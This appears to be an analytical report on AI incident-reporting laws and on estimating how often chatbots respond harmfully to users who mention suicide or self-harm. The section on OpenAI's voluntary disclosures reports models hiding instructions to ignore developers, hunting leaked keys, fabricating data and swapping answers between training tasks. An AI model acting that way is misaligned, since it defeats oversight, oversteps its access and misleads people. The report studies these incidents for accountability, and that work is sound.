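| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases the organisations that use them | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches |
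| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same kinds of incident | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death from a stolen model or loss of control, and some deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, similar to California's | 72 hours |

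*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, points out that the EU reports go to different authorities and that nobody is required to combine or publish them. It adds that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The American laws are narrower still and do not require companies to make their incident reports public.

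The EU definition could cover a suicide, because it includes incidents that lead to a death "directly or indirectly". But a provider has to report an incident only if there is a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Drug monitoring collects reports first and assesses the cause later. If a chatbot company has to judge whether its product contributed to a death before reporting it, the cases that most need outside investigation may never reach a regulator.

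In California, one user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally count as a critical safety incident. It falls far short of 50 deaths in a single incident, and similar cases elsewhere are not added to the total. It also involves neither a stolen model nor a loss of control in the usual sense. A separate California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures will not show how many injuries or harmful answers occurred.

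Less severe harms mostly fall outside all these laws. Nobody has to report a chatbot that encourages self-harm if the user comes to no harm, or one that gradually makes a user lonelier and more dependent on it.

### OpenAI's reports of incidents without injury

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing incident reports that no law required. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which the company's models misbehaved but apparently injured nobody. In one, an unreleased model put instructions to ignore developer messages into summaries it wrote for its own later use. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looked for leaked access keys on GitHub, then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Models also used an internal software store to swap answers between training tasks that should have been separate.

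Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, have no fixed deadline. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

These reports resemble pilots' reports of near misses. They can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone, and people can use them without agreeing on how to weigh different injuries. But they don't show how common a problem is, since 27 faulty summaries could be 27 out of a thousand or out of a billion. The deadlines also don't help with incidents that nobody notices. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the previous October, so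 the company may have taken months to find some of them.

The scheme is voluntary, OpenAI decides what to publish, and none of the six reports concerns a user in distress. Shortly before the reports appeared, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover misalignment incidents OpenAI had already disclosed.

### Estimating the number of harmful conversations

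With no compulsory reports to count, Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the scale of the problem from public figures. They begin with a monitoring question in four parts, which works as a case definition:

- Subject: conversations between US users and conversational AI systems.
- Opportunity: the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- Risk event: the system encourages, or fails to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
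- Timeframe: each calendar year, here 2024 and 2025.

Press-based incident databases were little help. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD's database.

The researchers relied instead on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at about 1.2 million people a week, out of more than 800 million weekly users worldwide. The researchers had to make an assumption at every step to get from this figure to a yearly total for all chatbots in the US.

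| Quantity | Figure used | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 | Steady growth between these dates |
| Share of those users in the US | About 18% | The share stayed the same |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot use | About 75%, falling to about 60% | Visits to websites reflect numbers of users |
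| Users with a relevant conversation each week | 0.15% | The share was the same in every week, in the US and on every chatbot, with one conversation per user |
| Undesired responses in those conversations | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's test results apply to real conversations, earlier models and other companies' chatbots |

For December 2025, if ChatGPT had about 63% of the market, the number of weekly chatbot users in the US would be

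850 million × 0.18 / 0.63 ≈ 243 million

and 0.15% of them is about 364,000 relevant conversations a week. Adding up all the months gives the yearly totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate | 60% | 33% |

The rate of undesired responses fell by almost half, but their number rose by about two-thirds because use grew much faster than the rate fell. The researchers call this pattern *mitigating*. They call a pattern *escalating* when both the rate and use rise.

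They also tried to quantify their uncertainty. They judged that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They then used a computer to draw random values from these ranges many times and classified each result. The result was mitigating in 58.6% of draws, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%. These percentages depend on the error factors, which the researchers describe as rough estimates.

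### How reliable is the trend?

The researchers assumed the same 60% rate for every month of 2024. The figure comes from OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI warns that it chose difficult examples likely to produce bad answers, so the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If the true rates were a tenth as high, the estimates would fall to 240,000 undesired responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, with the same upward trend.

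The evidence that responses improved is better. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of undesired responses fell by about 61%, from 23% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 9% for the October version. OpenAI estimates that the share fell by 65% in real conversations. The two figures are close, but both come from the company. OpenAI published no comparable figures for models before GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, so the estimate for early 2024 has little support.

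Comparing whole years also hides changes during 2025. Under the researchers' assumptions, undesired responses rose to roughly 600,000 in July and then fell to about 126,000 in December, below the 2024 average of 200,000 a month. A regulator who saw only the annual totals would think the number was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

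The 0.15% figure is uncertain too, partly because such conversations are rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a relevant conversation in a given week, and a detector catches 80% of these users but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 0.18% of all users, and more than half of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives but does not publish how many. Even clinicians don't fully agree about what a good response is. When they rated the same answers, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

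ChatGPT may also be unrepresentative of other products. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, many of whom use character chatbots designed to agree with them. Character.AI, the largest such platform, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. If its chatbots responded worse than ChatGPT, the national estimate would not reflect the difference.

The largest unknown is how many users hurt themselves because of the undesired answers that chatbots gave in the 4 million conversations. There would be 400 injuries if one user in 10,000 did, but only four if one in a million did. The other 8 million conversations may have prevented some injuries. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would subtract the harm that chatbots prevent, but there is no figure for that either.

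### Does chatbot use cause the harm?

About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 153 million weekly users in the US at the end of 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues' figures. If they resembled the general population, about 21,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, or 400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would have used it shortly before their deaths because so many people use it every week.

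A small effect would be hard to detect against this background. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, they would cause about 210 extra deaths a year among these users, more than four times the number in California's definition of a catastrophe. But the national total of nearly 50,000 can change by several hundred from year to year for other reasons.

Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve the problem, because people in distress may turn to chatbots more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies suggest that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. Suppose that severely depressed people have a yearly suicide risk of 100 in 100,000 and everyone else has a risk of 5. If 30% of heavy chatbot users are severely depressed but only 10% of light users are, the two rates are

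heavy users: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 = 33.5 per 100,000

light users: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 per 100,000

In this example, heavy users would die by suicide more than twice as often even though chatbots have no effect on anyone. Loneliness and chatbot use could also increase each other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use could then deepen their disconnection from others.

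### Trials and a year-long cohort

A randomised trial would remove this bias, but suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect an effect. Detecting a doubling from 14 to 28 deaths per 100,000 would require following about 168,000 people in each arm for a year. Researchers have therefore measured changes in loneliness and well-being, which are far more common than suicide but only loosely indicate suicide risk.

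In one such trial, from MIT and OpenAI in 2025, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or in one of two voice styles, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. But the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of use but couldn't show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one.

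A smaller trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include such a group. Every day for 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, a moderate effect. It is good evidence against a large average effect within three weeks, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, a slow one, or serious harm to a few people.

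The best recent evidence on longer-term use is a cohort study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so later as well, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being.

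The links were weak. Each standard deviation of more intensive use at the start was associated, through continued use, with later well-being that was about 0.03 standard deviations lower. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. The researchers plausibly suggest that chatbots displace human company, but they measured later chatbot use, human contact and well-being in the same survey. The results would look much the same if people who became unhappy for some other reason saw their friends less and used chatbots more. The 63% who did not complete the second survey may also have differed from those who did.

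Given these studies, a large effect on the average user is unlikely, but chatbots may still endanger a vulnerable minority. The developers could investigate that minority better than anyone else because they already release new models to many millions of people. If OpenAI gave a safer model to half of its American users a week before the rest, about 200 people in each half would die by suicide that week, enough to detect a difference of roughly 28% between the groups. Researchers would have to link accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Delaying a safer model just for the experiment would also be hard to justify, though companies often release models in stages anyway.

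### What lawsuits can and cannot add

Families have sued several chatbot companies, alleging that inadequate safeguards contributed to a relative's death. Lawsuits can produce evidence that surveys lack, including the full conversations, their timing, and internal documents about what the company knew. The conversations, which can run to thousands of messages, may show whether a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help or supplied information that the person then used. This is much stronger evidence about an individual death than the fact that the person used a chatbot.

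Litigation is poor evidence of how often chatbots contribute to self-harm. Families are more likely to sue if they can find the conversations and afford a lawyer, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to go to court. Many cases also end without a ruling, and a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death. Mengesha and colleagues note, for example, that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health.

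Courts and public-health researchers need different kinds of proof. Suppose a chatbot raised the number of suicides among its users from 100 a year to 130. It would have caused 30 deaths a year, but the chance that it caused any particular death would be 30/130, or 23%. American civil courts generally require plaintiffs to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so every family relying on statistics alone would lose. A family with chat transcripts that strongly implicated the chatbot might still win, but that verdict would not show how many deaths the chatbot caused in total.

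Researchers could get closer to the total with a case-control study, a standard method for rare outcomes. They would compare the chatbot records of everyone in a region who died by suicide with those of people who did not, matched for age, sex and psychiatric history. The study would include deaths whether or not the family sued, and the researchers wouldn't need to know how many people use chatbots nationally. They would need access to the conversations, either granted by the companies or required by law.
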